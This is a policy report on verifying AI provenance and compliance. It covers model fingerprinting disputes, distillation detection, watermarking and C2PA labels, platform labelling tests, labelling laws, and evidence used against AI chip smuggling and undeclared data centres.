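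*FIT-Print* (2025) shows that a dishonest accuser can also falsely claim that an independent model was built from theirs, by choosing test questions that many models answer alike. Registering the fingerprint with a timestamp prevents the accuser from inventing it after the rival's model appears. This doesn't help if almost any model would match the fingerprint, so whoever keeps the registry would also need to check for that.

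Even when a match is genuine, the suspect model's developer may have built on a third company's model without knowing where that company got it. If the suspect model matches none of the prompts, it may be unrelated, or later training may have removed its fingerprint. Many older models have no fingerprint, and a maker can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Comparing weights: Pangu and Solar

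Tests that need no planted mark compare two models directly. Anyone, including outsiders with no stake in the result, can run them on published weights. They also work on models whose makers never planned for a dispute.

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025) measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each layer of twelve models, separately for four groups of weights. This gave four curves per model. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the curves of each pair of models, where 1 means that the curves have the same shape. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

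The method also matched some known descendants to their parents. Nvidia's Nemotron, openly built on Meta's Llama 3.1, had almost the same curves as Llama. Alibaba's Qwen team had converted a model from an ordinary design into a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of its weights for each token, and the converted model also had almost the same curves as the original. Pangu is a mixture of experts too, and Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had made it by the same kind of conversion.

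The match was unusual, but models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9 with one another, so a high score doesn't always mean that one model came from the other. Yoon and colleagues also say that the curves reflect a model's architecture as well as its training, so similar designs could produce similar curves. They cite the pattern's survival through Pangu's training on 13 trillion tokens as proof that the method is robust, but this is circular because it assumes that Huawei started from Qwen. They also guess that a difference between the two tokenizers arose during the conversion, so neither a match nor a mismatch between the tokenizers would have counted against their theory.

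Other evidence also suggested that Pangu was built from Qwen, but did not prove it. Zhang (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained a Qwen copyright notice. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee also alleged that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu on top of another manufacturer's model. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had followed the relevant standards in using other open-source code, which would explain the notice. The Decoder found that the accusation had disappeared from GitHub, where the accusers had posted it.

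A similar dispute in South Korea ended differently. On 1 January 2026 the head of one startup claimed that Solar Open 100B, from another startup, Upstage, was a copy of a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found 96.8% similarity in some of the weights, and that copying would have broken the national programme's "from scratch" rule. The next day Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints (saved snapshots of the model) to about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that about 2,000 more watched online, and that Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion.

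This kind of false similarity is easy to produce. The weights (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity, a common score, of 0.987 because all the numbers are close to 1. But their correlation is −1, the lowest possible, because any weight above average in one set is below average by the same amount in the other.

*solar vs glm*, a later analysis on the accuser's own GitHub page, included the comparisons that the claim had lacked. The correlation with GLM was almost 1.0 for a model that descended from it and about 0.02 for an independent model. The analysis concluded that the part of the weights behind the accusation was not enough to decide the matter. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the affair ended within days with technical verification and a public apology.

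Upstage could clear itself quickly because it had kept its training records. A developer that deletes its records can do little more than deny the accusation, even if it is innocent. A verifier could test such records by re-running a random sample of the training, provided the developer had handed over hashes of its checkpoints during training.

### Comparing behaviour

When a developer doesn't publish its model's weights, a verifier has to rely on the model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. A fine-tuned model usually agrees with its parent more than with other models, but no fixed level of agreement proves descent. They therefore also compare the suspect with unrelated control models, and report a match only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

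In a trial on more than 600 public models, the test used 3,000 prompts and found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. Using more prompts found more derived models but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. For example, medical models trained on the same textbooks may give similar answers even if different developers built them.

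The choice of controls can matter more than the number of questions. In the more varied of the two collections, when Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, more than nine in ten accusations were wrong. An accuser who chooses the controls can therefore strongly influence the verdict.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes a test that gets around the problem of shared data. Developers shuffle their training examples, and a model retains more from the examples it saw last. The test checks whether the suspect model's text shows traces of the order in which the original model saw its examples. Another company training on the same data would have shuffled it differently. The original developer must have kept a record of the order, which would be more convincing if the developer had deposited a digest of it before the dispute.

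### What ordinary changes do to the evidence

Most studies of fingerprint survival look at changes that developers make for reasons other than removing the fingerprint. Planted fingerprints now survive such changes fairly well in their inventors' own tests. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a method that detected its fingerprint in all 57 trials, covering three models under 19 conditions each. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), another new fingerprint remained fully readable after model merging, while several older ones did not.

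A perfect score in a small trial doesn't rule out errors. The method that succeeded in all 57 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 5%. The same study tested three unmarked models and flagged none of them, but a test that wrongly flagged half of all unmarked models would get the same result one time in eight.

Weight comparisons vary more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two existing scores dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while its own score stayed close to a perfect match for all of them. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint still recognised a Llama model after fine-tuning badly damaged the model's performance. A verifier therefore needs to know how a score behaves after heavy training before using a low result to clear a developer.

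Deliberate evasion is harder to detect than routine fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues tested their method only against developers who did not know about it, and *Stemma* (2026) also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade its questions. The success rates are therefore best read as the chance of catching a careless or indifferent developer. The chance of catching a determined one is probably lower, but these studies don't measure it.

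### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation leaves fainter evidence because the new developer never has the original weights. The original developer can watermark its model's answers with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, then look for traces of that pattern in the suspect model's output.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 "student" models of 24 designs on a marked "teacher" model's solutions to maths problems. In the most favourable of three watermark settings, their test detected 79% of the students at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. In the least favourable setting, their test detected 45%, compared with about 1% for the best earlier method.

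The watermark depends on a secret key, so the test compared the suspect's text with the teacher's text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody had used. If the suspect has no connection with the teacher, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to give the closest match, so it comes first one time in 1,000. This figure doesn't depend on an assumed chance of accidental matches. It also holds when the suspect's answers resemble each other, which undermines the calculation for secret prompts.

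Compression that left the students usable lowered detection by at most three percentage points. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, left the evidence intact. Ordinary further training on unmarked text cut detection to a third of the students or fewer, although someone with access to the weights could still find the traces. The evidence also appeared only in the subject the students had learned. When Chang and colleagues tested students that had learned mathematics on casual conversation, the detection rate was no better than chance, so a negative result in one subject is weak evidence about the others.

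*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no watermark. It measures the surprisal of a possible teacher's answers, meaning how improbable they are, under both the suspect model and an earlier version of it. Suppose that surprisal falls from 1.20 under the earlier version to 0.90 under the suspect for teacher A's answers, and from 1.00 to 0.95 for teacher B's. A is more likely to be the teacher, because the drop is 0.30 for A and only 0.05 for B. Measuring only the suspect would be less reliable, because some teachers write text that is predictable for every model.

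The method picked the right teacher for all 19 models that Rawat and colleagues trained and for all seven public models whose teacher was known. But the true teacher was always among the candidates in these experiments, and deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. When they removed the true teacher from the list and had not tuned the method on it, the method wrongly named another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It also failed completely when it had only the teacher's final answers and not the reasoning that led to them. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so the method would often fail where a company most wanted to use it.

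Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose origins are uncertain. QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, appeared closest to DeepSeek's R1, and R1 appeared close to OpenAI's o1 and to an earlier QwQ. The team calls these results preliminary, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from one another. One team member works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research, so outsiders may want to repeat the R1 test in particular.

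Governments and companies have made much firmer accusations. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). OpenAI made its own allegation against Moonshot three weeks later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry had already said that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). Tests on the models would let outsiders check such claims without the accuser's logs, but a court would need to know how often each test wrongly identifies a model as distilled.

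## Do labels on AI-made images, sound and text stay attached?

The kind of watermark that can reveal that a rival trained on a model's answers can also show ordinary readers that AI wrote a text. AI companies label images, video and sound so that people can tell AI made them. These labels are hard to keep attached, because anyone can copy, crop and repost a picture, and many of the programs that handle it discard information they don't need.

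Companies use two main kinds of label. Signed metadata is a statement about the content, stored in the same file, and a watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Watermarks survive ordinary handling better, but signed metadata is harder to forge.

### A signed statement in the file

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its label, the Content Credential, uses the same kind of signature as an AI chip's attestation. C2PA describes roughly this process:

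1. A camera or program writes statements about the file, such as which device or AI system made it and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a digest of the content and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs everything with a private key and usually stores the result in the file.
4. A checking program, or validator, recalculates the digest, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

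This check fails if the picture or the statements change. But a program can remove the credential by saving the file without it, and C2PA says its design does not protect against complete removal.

A valid credential shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful, because a signer can sign a false statement. Credentials are also of little use for most text, because they need a file format that can hold them, such as PDF, and a paragraph copied out of the PDF no longer carries the credential.

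### A pattern in the words

When a language model picks its next token, it often has several good options. A text watermark influences the choice in a way that only someone with a secret key can detect.

In a watermarking scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" at each step. A strict version allows the model to choose only green tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that a softer version makes green tokens more likely but still lets the model use other words when it needs them. Anyone with the key can identify and count the green tokens in a text without access to the model.

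*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test. Let n be the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G the number of green tokens in the text. The score is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore scores 30/7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would have 130 or more green tokens. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses a threshold of 4, so this text would count as watermarked.

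Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 40-token text with the same 65% share of green, 26 tokens are green, compared with 20 expected by chance. The score is 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score at least that high. At that share, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach a score of 4.

Editing weakens the pattern. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text, the 100 untouched tokens still contain about 65 green ones, but the 100 new ones contain only about 50, the number expected by chance. The total of 115 gives a score of 2.1. With half its tokens rewritten, a text would need more than 700 tokens to reach 4. The loss can be larger, because each green list depends on the words before it, so changing one word can also affect the test for those that follow.

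Predictable text carries little evidence of a watermark, however long it is. A model reciting a famous poem or completing a standard legal clause has almost no choice of words, so the watermark has little to influence.

Like the calculation for secret prompts, the figure of one in 75,000 assumes that the matches are independent, but repeated phrases can make them dependent. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. A university that used such a test on student essays would need to measure the error rate on texts known to be the students' own work.

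### Google's SynthID

Google extended its SynthID watermarks to text and video in 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the text version uses a knockout tournament to choose each token.

In a version with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities. The secret key and the last four tokens of the text give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties decided at random. The winner of the final becomes the next token. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds. The checker averages the scores of all the tokens in a text, and this average is about one half for unmarked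 text and higher for watermarked text.

This design can preserve the quality of the model's writing because each token keeps its original probability of being chosen, averaged over the random scores. Google compared watermarked and unmarked answers among nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found that users' thumbs-up rates differed by only 0.01%. The question of quality came up again in August 2026, when Anthropic described how it would mark Claude's text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

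### What platforms keep and what they show

Between October 2025 and September 2026, journalists and researchers repeatedly uploaded AI-made files to large social media platforms to see what happened to the labels.

Washington Post reporters posted one video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight removed its Content Credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to see, and it didn't mention AI.

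Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put up 516 posts on five platforms in the same period and found correct labels on 169. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second round in 2026, with more than 200 files, in which most of the platforms had improved.

In the most recent of these tests, from 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried at least one standard signal that a platform could have read.

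| Test | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, 2026 | Over 200 files on 5 platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 61% |

The rates have probably risen, but the tests used different tools and platforms, so the table can't show by how much. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second test and 14 of 17 files in September. Part of that difference may come from which signals the files carried. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that Instagram seemed to read an older kind of photo metadata but not C2PA's, LinkedIn did the opposite, and only Pinterest read both. A file could therefore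 carry a good label in a form that the platform didn't check.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also retested the uploads they could download. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, but OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still recognise their companies' files. This fits how the labels work, since an invisible watermark stays in the picture when a platform saves a new copy without the metadata.

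The same team also examined 500 public posts by hand. Among those found with search words such as "war" and "flood", it identified 43 deepfakes (realistic fakes that could pass as genuine), and only 14 of these had a platform label. Posts found with words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai" were labelled more often, possibly because people who advertise their use of AI are less likely to strip the signals. The sample is small and the annotators may have missed the best fakes, but the result suggests that the 61% success rate for ordinary uploads overstates how often platforms label posts by people who want to deceive.

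### How well do watermarks withstand deliberate removal?

Surviving a platform's file conversion is a much easier test than surviving an opponent. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, rated the best available versions of each method:

| | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Both, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists forgery | Yes | No | Yes |
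| Survives handling by platforms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resists deliberate removal | No | No | No |

They cite researchers who removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly from images and sound with minimal loss of quality. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner of a video, are weaker, and novices can remove them. The team expects a state could defeat every method it studied. For text, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting weakens their watermark, although thorough rewriting usually also changes the text significantly.

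Microsoft's preferred design links the two methods. The AI company signs the metadata, keeps a copy in a database that serves as a registry, and watermarks the picture with a reference number. If a platform strips the metadata, a checker can use the number to look up the stored copy.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the metadata, the watermark and a comparison with a database of known files. Only 20 combinations justified high confidence, and all of them required the file to match the original exactly. When a platform compresses a picture, its digest changes, so it no longer matches exactly. The watermark may still reveal where the picture came from, but the checker can't be sure that nobody has altered it since.

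In October 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google let the public use its watermark detector, so readers had to trust the companies. By September 2026 Rijsbosch's team could use free checking tools from both. But deceivers can use public tools too, and Young and colleagues recommend additional safeguards before a company releases one.

### Genuine marks in the wrong place

A label can also stay attached but be wrong. Watermarks don't resist forgery on their own, so someone could discredit a genuine photograph by adding a watermark that marks it as AI-made. Even an accurate label can mislead. Some photo apps use AI to touch up pictures without the user noticing, and a validator that shows only "AI" then makes a real photograph of a riot look fake. Microsoft's team recommends showing viewers which part of the picture changed, with a small copy of the original where possible, so they can see whether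 the edit matters.

People can also falsely label an image as authentic. In 2025 a photographer who uses the name Horshack showed that Nikon's C2PA cameras could put a genuine Nikon signature on an image they had not taken. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company cancelled every certificate it had issued and paused its authenticity service.

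Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocations. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) reported that one of Adobe's tools still showed the signature on an AI image as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. C2PA makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. A European pharmacist's scanner, by comparison, must check the registry to see whether a pack's number has already been retired.

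Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and a private firm concluded that C2PA's specifications don't achieve their own security goals. They found that dates could be wrong without a validator detecting it, and that C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of their makers' own claims. These findings are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's "yes" for resistance to forgery, which describes the best implementations, not the average product. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, though it openly describes many of the weaknesses in its report.

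The two teams agree about cameras. A camera signs pictures while in its owner's hands, so its key faces the same danger as the key in an AI chip. Young and colleagues think an ordinary offline device cannot provide high confidence unless its maker protects the key in secure hardware. An AI company that signs pictures in its own data centre can protect its key more easily, because the person who might want to misuse it never has the machine.

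### Who wants the label to survive?

News agencies and photographers who sell pictures want their marks to stay on their images, and they will look after those marks even if no law requires it. A news agency loses readers' trust if a fake circulates under its name, and IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* explains how publishers can use the metadata to state that they are the source. Nikon advertised its credentials as protection against falsification for people and companies in the imaging industry.

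Platforms gain much less from a label. They have to build and maintain the software that reads and shows it, and some studies that Rijsbosch's team cites found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, viewers don't see the data.

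A deceiver has the file, so he can try to remove the label. He may not need to, because he can choose a tool that adds none.

That option exists largely because of open models. A company can watermark every answer from a model it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, it can only ask users to keep the watermark, because they run the model on their own computers. Dathathri and colleagues at Google list this among the limits of their watermarking method.

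### What a missing label proves

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA credential as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pictures in someone's feed are AI-made and the platform labels 60 of them. Of the 940 unlabelled pictures, 40 are AI-made, or about 4%, compared with 10% of the whole feed. A missing label is therefore slight evidence that a picture is real. If the platform labelled about a third of the AI-made pictures, the rate that Rijsbosch's team found for deepfakes in risky contexts, about 7% of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-made.

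If cameras sign 95% of genuine photographs and the signatures survive, only 45 of the 900 genuine pictures have no label. The same 40 AI-made pictures are also unlabelled, so almost half of the unlabelled pictures are fake. A missing label is good evidence of a fake only if genuine pictures rarely lack one, just as a gap in an American medicine's sales records is suspicious only if legitimate medicines rarely have gaps.

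Genuine photographs are far from that point. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures with AI edits. A photograph without AI edits from one of these phones therefore has no credential, just like a fake whose credential someone has removed.

Reaching that point would also harm some honest people. The 45 in the example might include someone who filmed police violence on an old phone. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and says that it doesn't want to create two classes of media. Young and colleagues raise the same concern about footage of atrocities. Some studies also find that partial labelling makes people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

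### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark theirs. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did, but the Act exempts anyone acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover many of the people who post deepfakes. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

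In June, the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, on how to comply (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

The AI Act doesn't require platforms to keep the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks and lists labelling deepfakes as one possible measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues read this as a clear expectation but not a direct obligation.

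California's AI Transparency Act goes further on this point. Since August 2026, it has required large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in their images, video and sound, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard origin data, keep it where technically feasible and show it to users. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that adds no such disclosures. Rules for camera makers take effect in 2028. If California enforces the platform rules, they will address the largest loss measured in the upload tests. The rule for hosting sites comes closer than anything else in these laws to addressing the problem of open models.

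The California law also requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Young and colleagues argue that current technology can't meet this standard. They also warn that platforms may end up displaying ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Microsoft has to comply with these laws, so it has an interest in weaker requirements, but its warning about metadata is sound, since viewers may trust a false date more if the platform displays it.

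China regulates every party in the chain. Its rules on "deep synthesis" require providers to mark AI-made content, and to label it conspicuously where it might mislead the public. They also forbid any person or organisation to delete, alter or hide the labels. Since September 2025, further measures have required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The ban on removal lets prosecutors charge a deceiver they have found, as a false export certificate does, but it doesn't help anyone recognise a file that has already lost its label.

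### The case for labelling honest sources

Supporters of labels have a good reply to much of this, which is that credentials are mainly meant to let honest sources prove themselves. They can do this even if every deceiver removes his own. If a broadcaster signs its videos, a viewer can check that a clip comes from it, and a platform can confirm that an account posting the clip belongs to the same organisation. A deceiver gains nothing by stripping the signature from such a video, because he needs a false signature. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from detecting AI content to certifying what is real.

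If that reply is right, signed metadata is much like a banknote's security features, which the holder wants to keep and a cheat has to forge. Security flaws in the C2PA standard would then matter more, because a forged credential does more damage when people rely on real ones. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

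Honest sources also need their credentials to last. US law, for example, requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. When a platform strips the metadata from an upload, it removes a news agency's proof of origin as well as evidence against a deceiver.

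## Which evidence does the verified party not control?

A smuggler can falsify his own paperwork, but the company that sold him the chips has an invoice, his bank has a list of transfers, and the people who moved the boxes may remember what was in them. He can lie to these people, bribe them or hide from them, but he can't directly change their records or memories. A state that wants to conceal a data centre has the same problem with its suppliers, its staff and other countries' satellites.

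### How agents found a warehouse of relabelled chips

In late 2025, American prosecutors charged several people over a network that allegedly sent Nvidia chips to China through warehouses in New York and New Jersey. Much of the evidence in BIS agents' sworn statements came from people the alleged organisers did not control.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong, who owned a Brooklyn technology company, a Houston company bought at least $60 million of chips from a large American supplier. The exporters allegedly relabelled chips with a fake brand and described them in export papers as adapters. On 10 May 2025, a representative of the logistics firm that stored the goods told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey, and gave them delivery orders and photographs of opened Nvidia products. Two days later, a team that included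 an undercover agent saw workers changing the labels at the warehouse. One worker later told agents that he had done this for Gong four or five times.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan, president of an IT company in Virginia, the intended recipient of the shipment that agents had detained thought the undercover agent had stolen it. An alleged conspirator offered $1 million for its release. Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the goods and discussed a false story to tell BIS. One of his employees agreed to give the agents information without payment.

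The summaries in both statements start with an investigation already under way, so they don't show what first drew the agents' attention. The agents note that they included only enough to show probable cause, and prosecutors have good reason to keep an informant's tip out of a public document. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five prosecutions with 14 defendants and describes how the goods moved, but not how investigators first heard of them.

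Five cases are a small sample, given that Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, and they are probably not typical. Gong's workers got their instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members, and an outside firm handled the boxes. Agents would have far fewer people to interview if a smuggler moved a few servers with one trusted partner.

Accomplices can also become witnesses. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a compliance check counted 2,107 servers after the real ones had gone to China and been replaced with dummies. But a recording captured Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others preparing to deceive a later government inspection. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, and his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty.

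### Invoices, customs records and bank transfers

A supplier's sales records identify the first buyer of its chips. They don't cover resale, but they can still reveal an implausible buyer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that exported 400 Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped another 50. Prosecutors found that, despite its name, the company had never completed a property deal.

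Banks have a separate record of the same trade. Janford's operators received $3.89 million in transfers from China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a company in the Houston operation called Hao Global and its owner received more than $50 million that originated in China. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They cite a bribery case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led to the seizure of over $100 million. Shell companies make this harder because each payment then looks like an ordinary business purchase.

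Customs data show large flows but miss small ones. Janford's $3.89 million is about 0.1% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, so no analyst would have found it there. Company registers can help explain a large gap once someone notices it. Kondi traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. Neither source works against a country that makes its own chips, because those chips never cross a border.

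### Trackers in the boxes

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. According to I-Connect007's summary, *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025), people in the server trade said the devices were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. Dell said it knew nothing of such a programme, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products.

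American police have used trackers like this for decades, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025), but their use on chips is new. A tracker can show that a particular box left its approved route, but not what happened to boxes without one. The authorities tracked only shipments they already suspected, so the trackers pose no risk to a smuggler who has attracted no suspicion. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities had used trackers on chips, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*.

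Smugglers respond to trackers by searching the goods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes alleged exports from October 2022 to July 2025 by two people who ran ALX Solutions, a Californian company. The affidavit in their case includes one alleged smuggler's advice: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it". But a smuggler who doesn't know which boxes have a tracker has to search all of them, so a few trackers can slow down a whole trade.

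### Seeing a data centre from outside

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used commercial images to find new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The nuclear sites in these examples have a fairly obvious purpose, but a picture of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing.

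Power use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts. An outside analyst who can estimate this to within 10% could be off by up to 14 megawatts, enough to hide 10,000 undeclared chips. By the arithmetic in the section on usage logs, 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about a month. If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, the same error could hide twice as much computing.

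Outside measurements can show that a declaration is badly wrong. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and concluded that the growth figures may have been exaggerated. A verifier could make a similar comparison for a country that declares 50,000 chips but uses enough power for 500,000.

A state can conceal the building, disguise its power use or split the computing among smaller sites. Splitting is the most serious problem, because 5,000 chips need only about 7 megawatts, which many factories also use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states promise not to interfere with each other's observations, as the START nuclear treaties did, but this wouldn't make a small site easier to see.

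### Staff who talk

Training a leading model takes a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Suppose 287 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. If threats cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a report falls to 25%. If the developer instead confines the secret to 20 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report is 18%. A state would probably do both, and would choose the 20 for their loyalty. AI may also help it keep the group small, since Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of engineers a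 project needs.

Financial rewards can make people more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds received $83 million after a $415 million settlement, according to Wasil and colleagues. Rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only after someone independently confirms the claim. The proposal to reward people who hand in forged banknotes had the same condition.

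Whistleblowers also need someone outside the organisation to tell. The compliance director at Safe Chain, the wholesaler in the HIV drug case, took her concerns to the owners who were running the fraud.

The main objection to relying on whistleblowers is that a state can silence its citizens. It can watch their homes and read their phones, so an anonymous web form is of little use. Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement require the relevant employees to visit a building that the verifier has secured, each for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. Inside, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. If the employer sent impostors, the verifier could compare their names with published papers and test whether they knew the job. Any impostor could also tell the verifier about the deception.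 An offer of asylum might persuade employees who fear for their safety to speak.

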